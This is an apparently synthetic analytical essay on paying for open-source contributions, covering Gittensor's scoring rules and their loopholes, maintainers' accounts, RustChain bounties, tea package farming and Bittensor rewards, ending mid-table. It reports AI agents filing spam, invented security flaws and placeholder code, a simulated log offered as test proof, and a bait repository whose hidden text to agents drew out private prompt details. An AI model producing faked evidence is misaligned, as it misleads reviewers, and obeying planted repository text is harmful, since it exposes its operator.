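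Gittensor's strongest deterrent to spam is a miner's credibility, which depends on the share of their pull requests that maintainers merge. By May, a miner needed at least 80% to earn anything. A miner who gets one careless submission in twenty merged would need another 75 merges to offset the nineteen rejections and stay at 80%. The threshold does much less to discourage trivial changes that maintainers accept without much thought. Every four of those merges also offset one rejection, which leaves room for riskier submissions.

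A miner near the threshold can stop earning after a single rejection. A miner with eight merges and two rejections is at exactly 80%. One more rejection lowers the rate to 73%, and the miner then needs four merges in a row to start earning again. This makes maintainers' decisions matter more, but gives miners a strong reason to argue with them.

Collateral discourages miners from leaving many unfinished pull requests in maintainers' queues. At the May default, Gittensor withholds 20% of the points that each open pull request could earn. If a miner has earned 100 points and has five open pull requests worth up to 90 points each, Gittensor withholds 90 of the 100 points while all five stay open. The final score can't fall below zero, so a new account with no earnings has no points to lose. Collateral therefore deters established miners more than newcomers, whereas a deposit paid in advance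 would affect both. Collateral also penalises miners for slow reviews, which they can't control.

The limit on open pull requests caps how many one account can have in the queue at once, but not how many it can complete in a month. In December, Gittensor reduced a miner's score for each open pull request above a threshold, and by April, according to eed3si9n, miners could have ten open at a time. The monthly total depends on how quickly maintainers respond. With ten open at a time and an average wait of five days, a miner can complete 60 pull requests in a month. If the wait falls to two and a half days, the miner can complete 120. Miners therefore benefit from pressing for faster reviews, and eed3si9n blames the limit for their constant pestering. A miner could also get around the limit with a second account.

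Time decay keeps miners from earning indefinitely from old work. Under the May defaults, a merged pull request keeps its full value for 12 hours and falls to half after ten days. If the decay follows the standard S-shaped curve, the pull request is worth about 12% after 15 days and reaches its minimum of 5% about two days later. It stops counting toward the score after 30 days. Most of the reward therefore arrives within two weeks of the merge, often before anyone has had time to find a subtle fault. None of the factors in the January formula reduces a miner's score if the project later removes the code.

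The ban on self-merging stops a miner from approving their own pull request in a project they control. It only checks whether the same account opened and merged the pull request, so it wouldn't catch a miner who uses two accounts or has a friend who agrees to merge everything. Either workaround requires a project on Gittensor's list, so the choice of projects is a more important defence than the ban.

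anderdc's defaults also include a penalty for work that reviewers send back. Each time a reviewer formally requests changes, the pull request loses 15% of its score. Miners therefore have a reason to test their code first instead of letting the reviewer find the mistakes. But the penalty also favours projects with undemanding reviewers, since an exacting one can cost a good contributor 30% in two rounds.

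On Gittensor, a pull request that closes a valid issue earns a third more, or two-thirds more if a maintainer wrote the issue. Maintainers usually know what their project needs, so the larger bonus is more likely to reward useful work. The smaller one is easier to exploit, since a miner could have an accomplice report a minor problem for the miner to fix. Gittensor also rewards people for discovering issues, so both could earn something unless its validity checks caught them.

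### The 2026 redesign

These penalties followed the same rules for every project on the list. In May 2026, anderdc added nine settings that could differ from project to project, including the collateral rate, the penalty for requested changes and the speed of decay. No project had set any of them at that point, so all still used the defaults.

Gittensor probably cut its list of eligible projects from about 4,000 to 10 in stages, since the README of Gittensor Hub, a dashboard for miners, mentions more than 200. A short list is easier to inspect and spares thousands of maintainers who never asked to take part, but it also concentrates the miners on fewer reviewers. According to TAO Daily, merges sped up after maintainers became more responsive in a few projects that the network's own team controls. The reviewers there are connected to the network that pays for the code, unlike the volunteer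 who maintained sbt.

Gittensor now gives maintainers a share of the reward, which compensates them for reviewing. Earlier formulas left them out. The effect on quality depends on how Gittensor calculates the share. If maintainers earn more when they merge more, they have a reason to lower their standards. A fixed payment for reviewing would avoid this but would give them less reason to clear the review queue.

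Each project can now define its own reward rule. TAO Daily describes one option that gives all of a project's emissions to the most recently merged pull request. This suits projects where code must beat a benchmark to get merged. Without such a test, a one-line correction could take the entire reward from a major improvement merged the day before.

By August 2026, at least one project on the list, Kata, had stopped paying for the amount of code. Kata runs contests between AI agents and labels each winning pull request according to its contest result, and Gittensor bases the reward on that label.

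Another proposal, *feat* (Matsx901, 2026), would give each project a fixed share of the total pool. Under the earlier rules, a project's weight multiplied the score of every pull request it merged, so a heavily weighted project could draw more of the pool by merging more pull requests. With fixed shares, extra pull requests would take money only from other miners in the same project.

That would limit splitting but not prevent it. If two miners in one project each write a 1,000-line change worth 120 points under the January rule, they divide the project's share equally. If one instead splits the change into ten and scores 945, that miner takes 89% of the share.

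anderdc closed the proposal because its code appeared to be copied from another contributor's unmerged work, a form of gaming that no formula had addressed. That work contained all 14 files that the pull request touched, and 12 of them were identical. The record does not show whether a person or an agent copied the code. A line count or a syntax tree gives copied code the same score as original code, so in this case a person had to recognise the copying. Miners have a direct interest in changes like this one because they help write the software that determines their pay. TAO Daily lists upgrades to Gittensor itself among the work that miners have delivered.

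### SourceCred's graph of contributions

An earlier project, SourceCred, tried to avoid scoring contributions one at a time. SourceCred's *credsperiment week 1* states the goal of measuring value robustly enough to pay contributors "without incentivizing distorted behavior or hurting the project". SourceCred based its method on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

SourceCred represented people and their contributions as points in a graph, with links between related ones. Scores, called Cred, flowed along the links, so a contribution gained Cred when other valued contributions or people connected to it. A pull request that later work often referenced could end up with more Cred than a larger one that nobody referenced. According to SourceCred's documentation, the project could then give people a token called Grain in proportion to their Cred.

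Scoring contributions by the links they attract reduces the gain from splitting work, since ten small pull requests are worth little more than one large one unless they attract more links in total. It can also recognise work that Gittensor's early formulas ignored, such as code review. SourceCred's software loaded reviews from GitHub as well as code, so it could credit reviewers.

The links are the weak point because the software also loaded likes from discussion forums and reactions from chat rooms, which take almost no effort to produce. If those links carry weight, a group of friends or fake accounts can raise one another's scores, much as Bittensor's founders feared colluding validators would. Sponsors who bought Grain also gained some influence over Cred scores. This let people correct the algorithm's mistakes, but it gave those with money a say in what counted as valuable.

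### Deep Funding's market in a jury's opinion

Deep Funding, a scheme for supporting the software behind the Ethereum blockchain, uses a jury's judgment to value projects. The forum post *Deep Funding* describes a market in which traders, some of them AI models or bots, bet on how much the jury would say each project is worth to Ethereum, because asking experts to assess every project would take too long. The market prices determine how much money each project receives. Judges examine only some projects, chiefly those whose prices are volatile or show signs of manipulation, and their verdict can override the price.

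One round had $350,000 to distribute. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders made money if their trades moved prices towards the evaluators' judgements and lost money if they moved prices away. Splitting pull requests earns nothing under this system, because the money goes to whole projects and no formula counts contributions.

Forecasters can still design a model around the scoring rule, as some did in an earlier Deep Funding contest that was run as a data science competition. Jurors compared pairs of projects and stated how many times more valuable one was than the other. The contest scored each forecast by its squared error on a logarithmic scale. If a juror valued one project at four times another, the correct answer was ln 4, or about 1.39, and a forecast of 1.0 had a squared error of 0.15.

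One entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* gave each of the 45 projects a single number for its strength and chose the numbers that minimised the same error. The entrant described the task as direct optimisation rather than a search for informative features of the projects. This was a legitimate way to compete, and it could predict the jury well on projects that jurors had already compared. But such a model uses no other information about a project, so it can't value a new one and would be of little use to a funder who wanted forecasts to replace some of the jury's work.

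The market version creates a different temptation, because a project's supporters can trade to raise its price. In a $350,000 round, raising a project's share from 1% to 3% is worth $7,000 to the project. If there is a 50% chance that judges will step in and restore the correct share, the expected gain is $3,500, and manipulation is profitable if the expected trading losses are smaller. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, which makes manipulation more expensive. The defence is likely to be weakest for obscure projects, where few traders know enough to bet against an inflated price and the judges might not notice a small, steady rise.

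## Maintainers' accounts of paid pull requests

Gittensor's scoring code shows what the network would pay for, but not what miners sent. The sbt maintainer, who blogs as eed3si9n, described their submissions in two posts. The first appeared in January 2026, while new miners were still arriving, and the second in April, on the day the maintainer removed sbt from the scheme.

Between 25 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, 23 contributors opened 145 pull requests. The project merged 132 pull requests and closed 194 issues, making this its busiest month in the maintainer's more than ten years there. The counts include the maintainer's own pull requests. Miners kept asking about old issues, so the maintainer closed the inactive ones, which account for some of the 194.

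Much of the work was useful. *sbt and the miners of the wild west* lists a fix for an unreliable test, a feature the Scala 3 team had requested, and support for lock files, which record the exact package versions a build uses. The maintainer had spent part of the winter holiday on another feature and got stuck, and a miner worked out the missing piece.

eed3si9n sorted the miners into two camps. The "senior" ones resolved easy and difficult issues, including some that the maintainer hadn't got round to in years. The "junior" ones needed several rounds of review to fix easy issues and often struggled with difficult ones. sbt is an unusual program, and eed3si9n did not take this as a verdict on anyone's general ability. At this stage the maintainer believed that the miners were sincerely trying to fix things.

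Even so, the maintainer wrote a contributor's guide, which sbt had never needed before. In it, the maintainer asked people to reproduce a bug before working on it, check that their change compiled and fixed the bug, and disclose any use of AI.

### Why sbt left

From 18 March to 18 April, 27 contributors opened 140 pull requests, and the project merged 126 and closed 78 issues. These counts include the maintainer's own work. The maintainer thought miners were opening fewer of the pull requests than at the peak, but had lost patience with the ones they still opened.

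One miner sent a fix for a warning that sbt failed to display. The pull request had a clear summary, a short code change and a test, and the miner had answered "N/A" to the question about AI use. Something about it bothered the maintainer, eed3si9n, who left it for a day or two and then realised that the bug no longer occurred in the current version of sbt. Almost any plausible change will seem to fix a bug that is already gone. eed3si9n came close to merging this one and worried that an attacker could get code into sbt the same way.

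Another miner claimed to have fixed a bug that made sbt's launcher count down twice. When the maintainer asked whether the miner had tested the fix by hand, the miner attached a log and the Python script that had produced it. The script printed the countdown messages a user would see, at ten times normal speed, without running sbt. The maintainer couldn't tell whether this was dishonesty or incompetence. Someone trying to deceive a reviewer would probably not have attached the script, so the miner, or an AI tool the miner used, may have mistaken a simulation for a test.

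Miners also pestered the maintainer for reviews, and some of their code would have been hard to maintain after they left. Code can pass its tests even if it contains hard-coded values or is written in a style that experienced Scala programmers avoid.

The maintainer, eed3si9n, began closing bad pull requests and blocking the people who sent them, partly to lower their credibility scores as a warning to other projects. Some blocked miners then went on the chat service Discord to apologise or negotiate. Their names and profiles suggested that many came from the Global South or other under-represented backgrounds, perhaps without formal training. The maintainer wrote, "I don't enjoy being rude to people," and thought the money might make a real difference to some of the miners.

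Blocking miners didn't solve the problem, because different ones appeared each week. Many other projects depend on sbt to build their software, so the maintainer felt obliged to treat every anonymous stranger as a possible attacker. eed3si9n feared that maintainers would burn out, that sbt would make a lot of people angry, or that a government would slip malicious code into the project. The same post thanks the miners for fixing or closing hundreds of neglected issues.

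### What a 90% merge rate leaves out

sbt merged about 91% as many pull requests as contributors opened in the first period, and 90% in the second. These figures are only approximate merge rates, because some of the merged pull requests may have been opened earlier. The maintainer's own work probably raises them too. If 45 of the 145 pull requests in the first period were the maintainer's and all of them were merged, the rate for everyone else was 87 out of 100.

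That would still be a high rate, but it doesn't measure how much work the reviewer did. At half an hour each, 100 pull requests take 50 hours to review, which is more than a working week of unpaid labour every month. If each needs a second round of the same length, the total rises to 100 hours while the merge rate stays at 87%.

A merge rate also counts a pull request accepted on first reading the same as one that took four rounds of corrections. It leaves out the time the sbt maintainer spent writing a guide, checking whether old bugs still existed and dealing with people who objected to being blocked. A few deceptive submissions also slow the review of honest ones, because the reviewer can no longer trust a tidy explanation or a test log.

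Reviewers' mistakes can raise the merge rate. If the maintainer had merged the fix for the bug that no longer existed, sbt's merge rate would have gone up slightly. Gittensor uses merge rates to decide which miners to pay, so the mistake would have counted in the miner's favour.

### What 22,756 tokens bought

RustChain, a small blockchain that gives larger rewards to people who run it on old computers, paid contributors directly in its own token. AutoJanitor's *Can AI Agents Do Real Open Source Work?* reports that the project paid 22,756 tokens to 214 recipients over seven weeks. The project valued each token at ten cents because one buyer had agreed to pay that much, which makes the total about $2,276. Rewards ranged from one token for starring a project on GitHub, which makes it look more popular, to 200 for finding a security flaw.

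The stars were easy to get, and 2,948 people gave one. Only 48 submitted code. Of those, 31 had a pull request merged, and five had at least three merged. Those five each earned more than 500 tokens ($50) and wrote developer tools, security fixes and governance systems.

AutoJanitor found that rewards of $1 to $2.50 worked best, because they were enough to get someone to spend an afternoon on real code. That is very low pay for an afternoon, so these contributors probably hoped the token would rise in value, wanted something other than money, or had an AI tool do most of the work. AutoJanitor also reports that a first payment made people about ten times as likely to submit again. But people who earn a first payment are already more capable or more interested than those who don't, so the payment may not have caused the difference.

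RustChain also opened a marketplace where AI agents could claim jobs and deliver the work themselves. They completed 124 jobs for about 770 tokens, or roughly 62 cents a job. The project rated as acceptable 80% of their promotional articles comparing RustChain with other systems, 70% of their translations, half of their test suites and 20% of their larger coding jobs. Only 5% of their security audits were acceptable, because agents reported flaws that didn't exist.

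AutoJanitor classed 40% of agents' submissions as spam, compared with 5% of people's. One agent posted 189 identical comments offering to work on bounties, and another opened 14 pull requests containing placeholder code in one afternoon. A common pattern was a single pull request that claimed six bounties, with 8,000 lines of code that ran but didn't connect to anything in the project. Maintainers closed 33 of these in one session.

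The first three rows of the table give AutoJanitor's figures. The last two follow from them, assuming the review times apply to every submission and a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 65% | 20% |
| Review time per submission | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Tokens paid per merged pull request | about 50 | about 30 |
| Review time per merged pull request | 15 minutes | 125 minutes |
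| Total cost per merged pull request | about $20 | about $128 |

Agents looked cheaper because the project paid them fewer tokens per merge, but they cost about six times as much once the reviewer's time is included. The comparison is rough, since AutoJanitor doesn't explain how the project told agents from people. The 65% figure may also be a share of people instead of pull requests, because it matches the share of people who got at least one pull request merged (31 out of 48).

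If the project ran the experiment again, it would set a minimum reward of ten tokens and pay for a star only after the person had a pull request merged. It would also build tools to spot agents' pull requests, and it would limit how many bounties somebody could claim because most of the spam came from claims. An agent's log from 13 April 2026, *bounty hunter agent* (2026), fits this pattern, as the agent posted seven comments on its first day but submitted only two pull requests, one of them for a RustChain bounty.

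AutoJanitor would also put agents and people on separate tracks. Separate tracks would help reviewers only if operators honestly identified their agents, and operators would have little reason to do so if the track for people paid better.

Elyan Labs, which built RustChain, benefits if readers believe that tokens turn strangers into committed developers, and the article ends by inviting other projects to copy its system. Its admissions about spam go against that interest, so they are more believable than its claims about loyalty.

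### Agents that look for bounties

Some agents search GitHub for paid work on their own. Anand (2026) describes one in *Bounty-Hunting Agent Ecosystem*. In June, Anand reported a bug in xarray, a data-analysis library, and sent a fix written with AI help. A few hours later, another account submitted a competing fix that included a PayPal address. On a different project, a maintainer had to tell the same account that no payment was involved.

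The account's profile described it as an autonomous contributor. By 24 June it had 3 merged, 27 open and 9 closed pull requests. An automated reviewer flagged one of the merged pull requests as spam, but the maintainer merged it anyway and thanked the account. Another went into HELPDESK.AI, a small project whose owner praised the code and asked to connect on LinkedIn. Anand's post describes that merge as looking more like an attempt to climb a contribution leaderboard than a real contribution. ChatGPT and Claude did most of Anand's analysis, so the post's guesses about which accounts are agents and why a maintainer merged something should be read with some caution.

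The maintainer of type-fest, a widely used programming library, tested the account's fix by hand, found that it failed and gave examples of where it went wrong. The account then revised the code to deal with one of the problems. Anand took this as a sign that the agent could do useful work with good feedback, but the maintainer had to check the code first.

In *I Let an AI Agent Hunt Open Source Bounties for 96 Hours*, zk0x (2026), a pseudonymous operator rather than a maintainer, reports giving an agent full control of a GitHub account on 28 May. The agent submitted 240 pull requests, and maintainers merged 72. The operator spent about $30 on computing and worked for four hours, which is 12.5 cents and one minute per pull request. Even a 1% chance of a $50 bounty is worth 50 cents on average, four times the computing cost of a pull request.

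In the first two days, the agent sent five pull requests to projects found in searches for bounties, and maintainers merged none of them. The operator decided that the agent was choosing the wrong projects and pointed it towards ones that had accepted its work before. Maintainers of four such projects merged 64 of 85 pull requests, while those of all the other projects merged 8 of 155.

HELPDESK.AI, the project whose merge Anand doubted, merged 28 pull requests from zk0x's agent, more than any other project, and accepted 80% of what the agent sent it. The agent may have improved during the four days, but the operator credits the change in merge rate to better targets. An operator can therefore raise an agent's merge rate by finding projects that accept more, without improving its code.

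zk0x has reasons to exaggerate, because the article promotes the operator's methods and future posts. Its counts of merged, rejected and open pull requests add up to 250, not 240. It claims earnings of $500 to $800, partly in tokens of uncertain value, while zk0x, in *I Built an AI Agent That Hunts GitHub Bounties 24/7*, promises readers "the $0 truth" about the same activity. The agent was also less independent than the article claims, since a person changed its strategy halfway through.

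### Bounties offered as bait

Some people post bounties without wanting the work done. Anand found two repositories that seemed to exist to attract agents. One, agent-playground, displays a notice to human developers, in an image, that its issues and bounties are synthetic and that it is used to study autonomous agents. The other, OpenAgents, advertises rewards of up to $9,000 but has a visible notice that they are symbolic and part of an academic study. According to Anand, it also contains hidden text, aimed at agents, that contradicts the notice.

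OpenAgents asked contributors to include details about their agent's instructions and the computer it ran on. Several agents complied and published private information. The instructions one of them published described it as a "GitHub money-making digital employee". An automated account closed pull requests with a message saying the fix was incomplete and inviting the sender to try again within two hours. When somebody opened an issue to warn agents that they wouldn't be paid, the account closed and locked it.

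The OpenAgents repository gained about 93 issues and pull requests a day between 21 May and 25 June, though some of the issues were bait that OpenAgents had posted itself. This figure comes from GitHub's numbering, which puts a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence. The warning, posted on 21 May, was number 2,234, and a pull request dated 25 June was number 5,502.

Some operators or agents adapted. One account's later pull requests revealed less, and another account withdrew two submissions to a different project after noting that the project had merged nothing since May 2025. zk0x's agent kept a blacklist of 16 repositories, including OpenAgents. Checking whether a project has ever merged anything is a sensible way to avoid bait, but it also steers agents towards projects with real maintainers, who then have more to review.

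Bait also makes the statistics on agents harder to interpret. Of the 12 pull requests from the account that Anand followed that were no longer open, maintainers had merged three, and the other nine were closed without being merged. Six of those nine had gone to OpenAgents, which never intended to merge anything. Excluding those, maintainers had merged three of six, and the account itself had closed one of the other three.

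### The networks' case for paying by merge

Gittensor's supporters say it is unfair that many open-source developers have long earned nothing for software that companies profit from. TAO Daily argues that earlier bounty platforms were clumsy and inconsistent about who got paid, whereas Gittensor pays automatically under a published rule. This lets people without a reputation or the right contacts earn money too, including some of the miners whom eed3si9n felt bad about blocking.

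After the company Ventura Labs took over Gittensor in December 2025, TAO Daily described Gittensor's aim as paying for software that works in production, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A merge is a reasonable way to measure this, and a network would struggle to find a better unpaid judge than the maintainer, who knows the project, has to maintain the code, and at sbt had no stake in the tokens.

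But relying on this free judgement also caused the problem at sbt, because the maintainer had to do the reviewing. TAO Daily's article also says that basic coding knowledge and a GitHub account are enough to start earning. People who took that advice and chose sbt would have faced a specialised program in an uncommon language, which may partly explain why the junior miners struggled there.

By May 2026, TAO Daily had reported results such as one miner's roughly 50 merged pull requests in the OpenCloud project, and first and second place in a hackathon. These results show that miners can produce work that people accept, but the article doesn't mention how long OpenCloud's maintainers spent reviewing the pull requests.

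Kata, one of the projects on Gittensor's list, is designed to decide merges without relying on a reviewer's opinion. Contributors submit an AI agent that looks for security flaws, and each contributor may have only one submission open. At scheduled intervals, the software tests every agent on the same secretly chosen problems and merges the best one if it beats the current champion. Maintainers only have to look at suspicious entries or blocked merges. This spares reviewers most of the work, but it requires a benchmark that measures the right thing, and few of the changes that miners sent to sbt could have been judged with a benchmark.

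### One project out of thousands

When miners began submitting pull requests to sbt, Gittensor listed around 4,000 projects. eed3si9n's posts show that a miner submitted a simulated log as proof of testing, and how a fix for a bug that no longer existed nearly passed review, but they can't show how often either happened elsewhere. Maintainers who had an unusually bad experience are more likely to write about it, and those who got a few good fixes from miners may never have noticed that a network was paying for them.

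It is also hard to tell how much of the burden the payments caused, because the sbt figures don't separate miners from other contributors and AI tools were spreading at the same time. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across the site in January 2023 and more than 90 million by 2026, and most GitHub projects have no token scheme. According to MacManus, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a backlog of almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026.

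Payment seems to concentrate submissions on particular issues. Archestra, an AI software project that pays bounties, received 27 pull requests for one issue, most of them untested, and someone on its team was spending half a day every week cleaning up. zk0x saw three competing pull requests appear within half an hour of HELPDESK.AI posting a bounty. A better test would compare a project before and after it joined a paying network, or similar projects that did and didn't join. It would also record reviewers' hours as well as merges.

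## Measurements of token farming and of reward allocation

Package registries and blockchains keep public records of many thousands of participants, so they provide broader evidence than one maintainer's account. Researchers have used these records to study two reward systems, the tea protocol and Bittensor. On tea, people published more than 200,000 packages, apparently only to earn tokens. They mostly used simple scripts rather than AI agents.

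A package is a piece of software that developers publish on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript, so that others can build on it. Each package lists the other packages it needs as dependencies. Max Howell, who created the package manager Homebrew, co-founded tea to reward the maintainers of packages that much other software depends on.

A maintainer registered a package by adding a small file called tea.yaml, which linked the package to a crypto wallet. Registered packages earned tokens every day in proportion to a score called teaRank (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2025, *Spilling the Tea*). A package's score depended mainly on how many other packages relied on it, directly or through a chain of dependencies. In February 2024, tea opened a trial network where participants earned points that they expected to exchange for tokens after the full launch.

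### How farmers raised their scores

Publishing a package on npm is free and declaring a dependency takes one line, so a farmer could register a package and then publish thousands of others that depended on it. Wyss and colleagues found a script for doing this inside one of the spam packages. The script named each package by joining two random words and adding a suffix, as in "beneficial_cougar_z3n", and then published it.

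Most of these packages contained little or no original code. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 100. Of these, 26 contained the starter files that a common web development tool generates, and 15 had no code.

tea kept the exact formula for teaRank secret, but said that it used a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a package's score were the base-10 logarithm of its number of dependents. One registered package with 10,000 dependents would score 4. If a farmer registered ten packages and made the same 10,000 spam packages depend on all of them, the ten would score 40 in total. A logarithm limits what one package can earn, but it rewards farmers for registering more packages.

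tea also monitored how quickly each package's tree of dependents grew, and flagged growth above a secret threshold. A patient farmer could publish slowly enough to stay below it. When Swierzy and colleagues looked up the highest-ranked projects on the trial network, npm no longer carried most of them or had replaced them with placeholders. Where records remained, the projects had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

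Other people tried to claim software they didn't own. In the trial network's first months, they sent hundreds of pull requests asking popular projects to add a tea.yaml file that named the sender as a maintainer. According to *What happened to tea* (2026), Howell called these requests "disgusting and counter productive". Later, tea required somebody to commit the file directly to the project, which made such claims harder.

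### How many packages farmers published

In April 2024, Sonatype's *Devs flood npm with 15,000 packages to reward themselves with Tea 'tokens'* drew attention to these packages. The security company Phylum then estimated in *The Great npm Garbage Patch* that about a quarter of the packages published to npm in the second quarter of 2024 were linked to tea.

Phylum's next estimate was much higher. Developers had published about 890,000 new packages since February, and Phylum examined a sample of 900. Heise online's *Open Source* reports that around 70% of the sample was spam, which would mean about 620,000 spam packages in six months. If the sample was random, the margin of error is only about three percentage points, so the estimate depends more on what Phylum counted as spam than on the sample's size.

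Wyss and colleagues studied the whole npm registry, using a copy they had kept for more than five years by saving packages as people uploaded them. Their snapshot from 17 March 2025 held 3,884,532 packages. Of these, 50,953 contained a tea.yaml file and another 484,595 depended on a package that did. Together they made up 13.8% of npm, but many were ordinary software that happened to rely on a few popular registered packages.

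To identify spam, the team looked for packages created in 2024 or later with no more than 350 downloads a week, a level that bots alone can produce. The packages also had to contain a tea.yaml file or depend on another spam package. This filter caught 207,101 packages, including 98.6% of those registered with tea.

The 98.6% is probably somewhat too high, because the filter would count an honest developer's new package as spam if few people had downloaded it. But there is good evidence that most of the packages were fakes. Only 2.7% of them had a file structure that no other package in the group shared, compared with 73.6% of the packages that passed as legitimate. The suspected spammers had also published an average of 38 packages per account, compared with about two for the other authors.

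Swierzy and colleagues used a stricter test and found 71,710 fake packages. Among other signs, they looked for packages whose dependencies had nearly all appeared within four weeks of the package itself. They checked 100 of the flagged packages by hand and found no legitimate ones, which implies with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all the flagged packages were legitimate.

AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes another count, which Amazon's security researchers made in late 2025.

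| Who counted | Period or date | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | April 2024 | Packages linked to tea | About 15,000 |
| Phylum | February to August 2024 | Spam in a sample of new packages | About 70%, or roughly 620,000 packages |
| Wyss and colleagues | March 2025 | Little-used new packages tied to tea | 207,101 |
| Swierzy and colleagues | Published May 2025 | Packages that met a stricter test | 71,710 |
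| Amazon | 24 October to 12 November 2025 | Packages that matched its detection rules | Over 150,000 |

These figures don't form a trend. Eight months before Amazon wrote that the campaign had "expanded exponentially" since Sonatype's report, Wyss and colleagues had found more spam than Amazon later did, and about 194,000 of the packages they found were still on npm. Amazon's dates are detection dates, and farmers may have published many of the packages long before.

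The number of packages is also a poor measure of the number of farmers. eSecurity Planet's *How 43,000 NPM Spam Packages Hid in Plain Sight for Two Years* reports that one running script could publish over 17,000 packages a day, enough to produce 150,000 in nine days. Wyss and colleagues traced their 207,101 packages to 5,442 accounts and grouped the accounts by the dependencies between their packages. One group had 157 accounts and 38,064 packages, while another had four accounts and 7,224 packages. A group could be one person's sybil accounts, but the dependencies can't prove it.

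### Amazon's detection rules and the "worm"

On 24 October 2025, Amazon added a rule to its scanner and combined it with AI, though Amazon didn't explain in its post what the AI did. Its researchers looked for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and circular dependencies between packages. By 7 November they had flagged thousands of packages. They checked the results and contacted the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which keeps a public list of malicious packages. OpenSSF gave each reported package an identifier within about 30 minutes, so that other organisations could block it.

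Amazon called the packages malicious but acknowledged that they contained no overtly malicious code. It also described their publication as "self-replicating". SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* made the stronger claim that the packages contained a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, objected that the packages weren't spreading by themselves. They included a script that published new packages in an endless loop, but somebody had to run it by hand because installing a package didn't start it. Even if npm had started the script during installation, it would have crashed because it looked for a file that wasn't there. Most developers also aren't logged in to npm with an account that can publish.

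The packages did spread through their lists of dependencies. Anyone who installed one spam package also downloaded the others it depended on, as with any normal package. Burckhardt, whose employer Socket also sells software security tools, traced the many packages to about a dozen accounts created for the campaign and found no sign that the farmers had taken over anyone else's accounts. This evidence suggests that the farmers were running a crude script.

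Few developers seem to have installed the packages by accident. Those containing the publishing script averaged 18 downloads a month, according to Snyk's *automated package publication incident indonesianfoods*, and bots could account for those downloads. The packages mostly burdened the people who run registries and security scanners. Socket's *tea xyz spam plagues npm and rubygems package registries* reports that RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, had to delay updates to its index while it cleaned up.

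The fake packages also distorted data that researchers rely on. Software security studies often treat the packages with the most dependents as a sample of important, trustworthy software. Swierzy and colleagues found that 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents were fakes. When the researchers also counted indirect dependents, no fakes reached the top 1,000, because many layers of other software depend on popular real packages.

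### Whether tea paid the farmers

In November 2025, tea stopped distributing rewards for the period affected by the spam and promised new rules. The tokens had no market value at that point, according to Slashdot's *Security Researchers Spot 150,000 Function-less npm Packages in Automated 'Token Farming' Scheme*. Farmers had been working for almost two years for points that might later gain value.

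tea also began checking identities. HackerNoon's *tea token furthers its availability on coinlist*, a tea press release, puts the number of wallets on the trial network at 385 million, many of them operated by bots. After the checks, 177,000 addresses remained, or about one in 2,200. In a May 2026 filing, the Tea Association, which governs the network, describes a further search for duplicates by "fingerprinting", without explaining how it worked.

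The filing set aside 4% of all tokens for people who had used the trial network and 1% for those who had developed software on it. It reserved another 15% for package maintainers, who would have to prove their contributions with cryptographic signatures. teaRank would still help decide the maintainers' shares, so maintainers would still have an incentive to invent packages that depended on theirs, although an invented package would now need a believable owner.

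The token went on sale on an exchange on 4 June 2026 and fell 75% from its opening price within an hour. A week later, tea had not given participants their tokens, and some who had passed the identity checks said tea now considered them ineligible. There is no sign that farmers had received anything they could sell by then.

Trial users would not have received much. Their 4% of the 100 billion tokens came to 4 billion, worth about $280,000 at the 11 June price of about $0.00007 each. If tea had divided them equally among the 177,000 addresses, each address would have received tokens worth about $1.58, or less if many people had sold at once. A farmer with many addresses could have earned more, but each address would have had to pass the checks.

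The farmers' hope of payment turned out to be mostly false, but the registries still had to clean up the spam. Some of it persisted, and OSV's *MAL-2026-3668* (2026) records that Amazon was still reporting a tea farming package in May 2026.

### Grant applications compared with automatic scores

Swierzy and colleagues compared tea with the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government programme that pays for work on widely used open source software. The fund, which had a budget of €17 million in 2024, asks maintainers to describe their proposed work and why their project matters. Staff technologists assess each application and outside experts review the ones that pass, which can take up to six months. The fund then pays as the work reaches agreed milestones.

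The researchers worked mainly from both programmes' published rules. They considered how fraudsters might cheat if they maintained no project, a moderately important one or a very important one. Somebody without a project could invent one, copy one or pretend to own one. Somebody with a real project could exaggerate its importance or, at the Sovereign Tech Fund, overstate the cost of the work.

They also examined how easily a maintainer could fake common measures of a project's importance. A script can invent a history of code changes or download a package repeatedly. GitHub stars are harder to fake because each one needs a separate account, but sellers offered them for €0.08 each, or €0.80 each from accounts that GitHub was less likely to detect.

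On tea, a fraudster only had to raise one automatic score. Swierzy and colleagues judged that creating fake dependents had a high chance of success, took moderate effort and carried no risk. At the Sovereign Tech Fund, a fraudster would have to keep several measures, and several years of their history, consistent. A reviewer might notice that a package had thousands of dependents but almost no downloads, or that no well-known project used it. An impostor who got past the reviewers would still struggle to collect the money, because reaching the milestones requires access to the real project.

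These are strong reasons to expect less fraud, but nobody has measured how much occurs. The fund doesn't publish the details of its assessments, and the researchers didn't test it with fake applications. Their conclusion also assumes that reviewers check applications thoroughly, which becomes harder if AI tools let many more people write plausible ones.

The extra protection comes from spending more on review. The Sovereign Tech Fund pays its own technologists to review, while Gittensor relied on the maintainers of listed projects. A process that takes months can suit a large maintenance contract, but it would be far too expensive for a bug fix worth $100. Swierzy and colleagues suggest ways to make a decentralised system harder to game, such as tying accounts to real people or letting established projects vote to exclude fakes, though they concede that voting would give maintainers more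 work.

### Stake and reward on Bittensor

Bittensor's records can be used to test whether the people who receive the most tokens are the ones the network rates as good at their work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) uses daily records from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets active at the time. For each subnet, the paper measures how closely rewards followed stake (the number of tokens a participant had committed) and how closely they followed performance.

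The table shows typical correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means no such relationship.

| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
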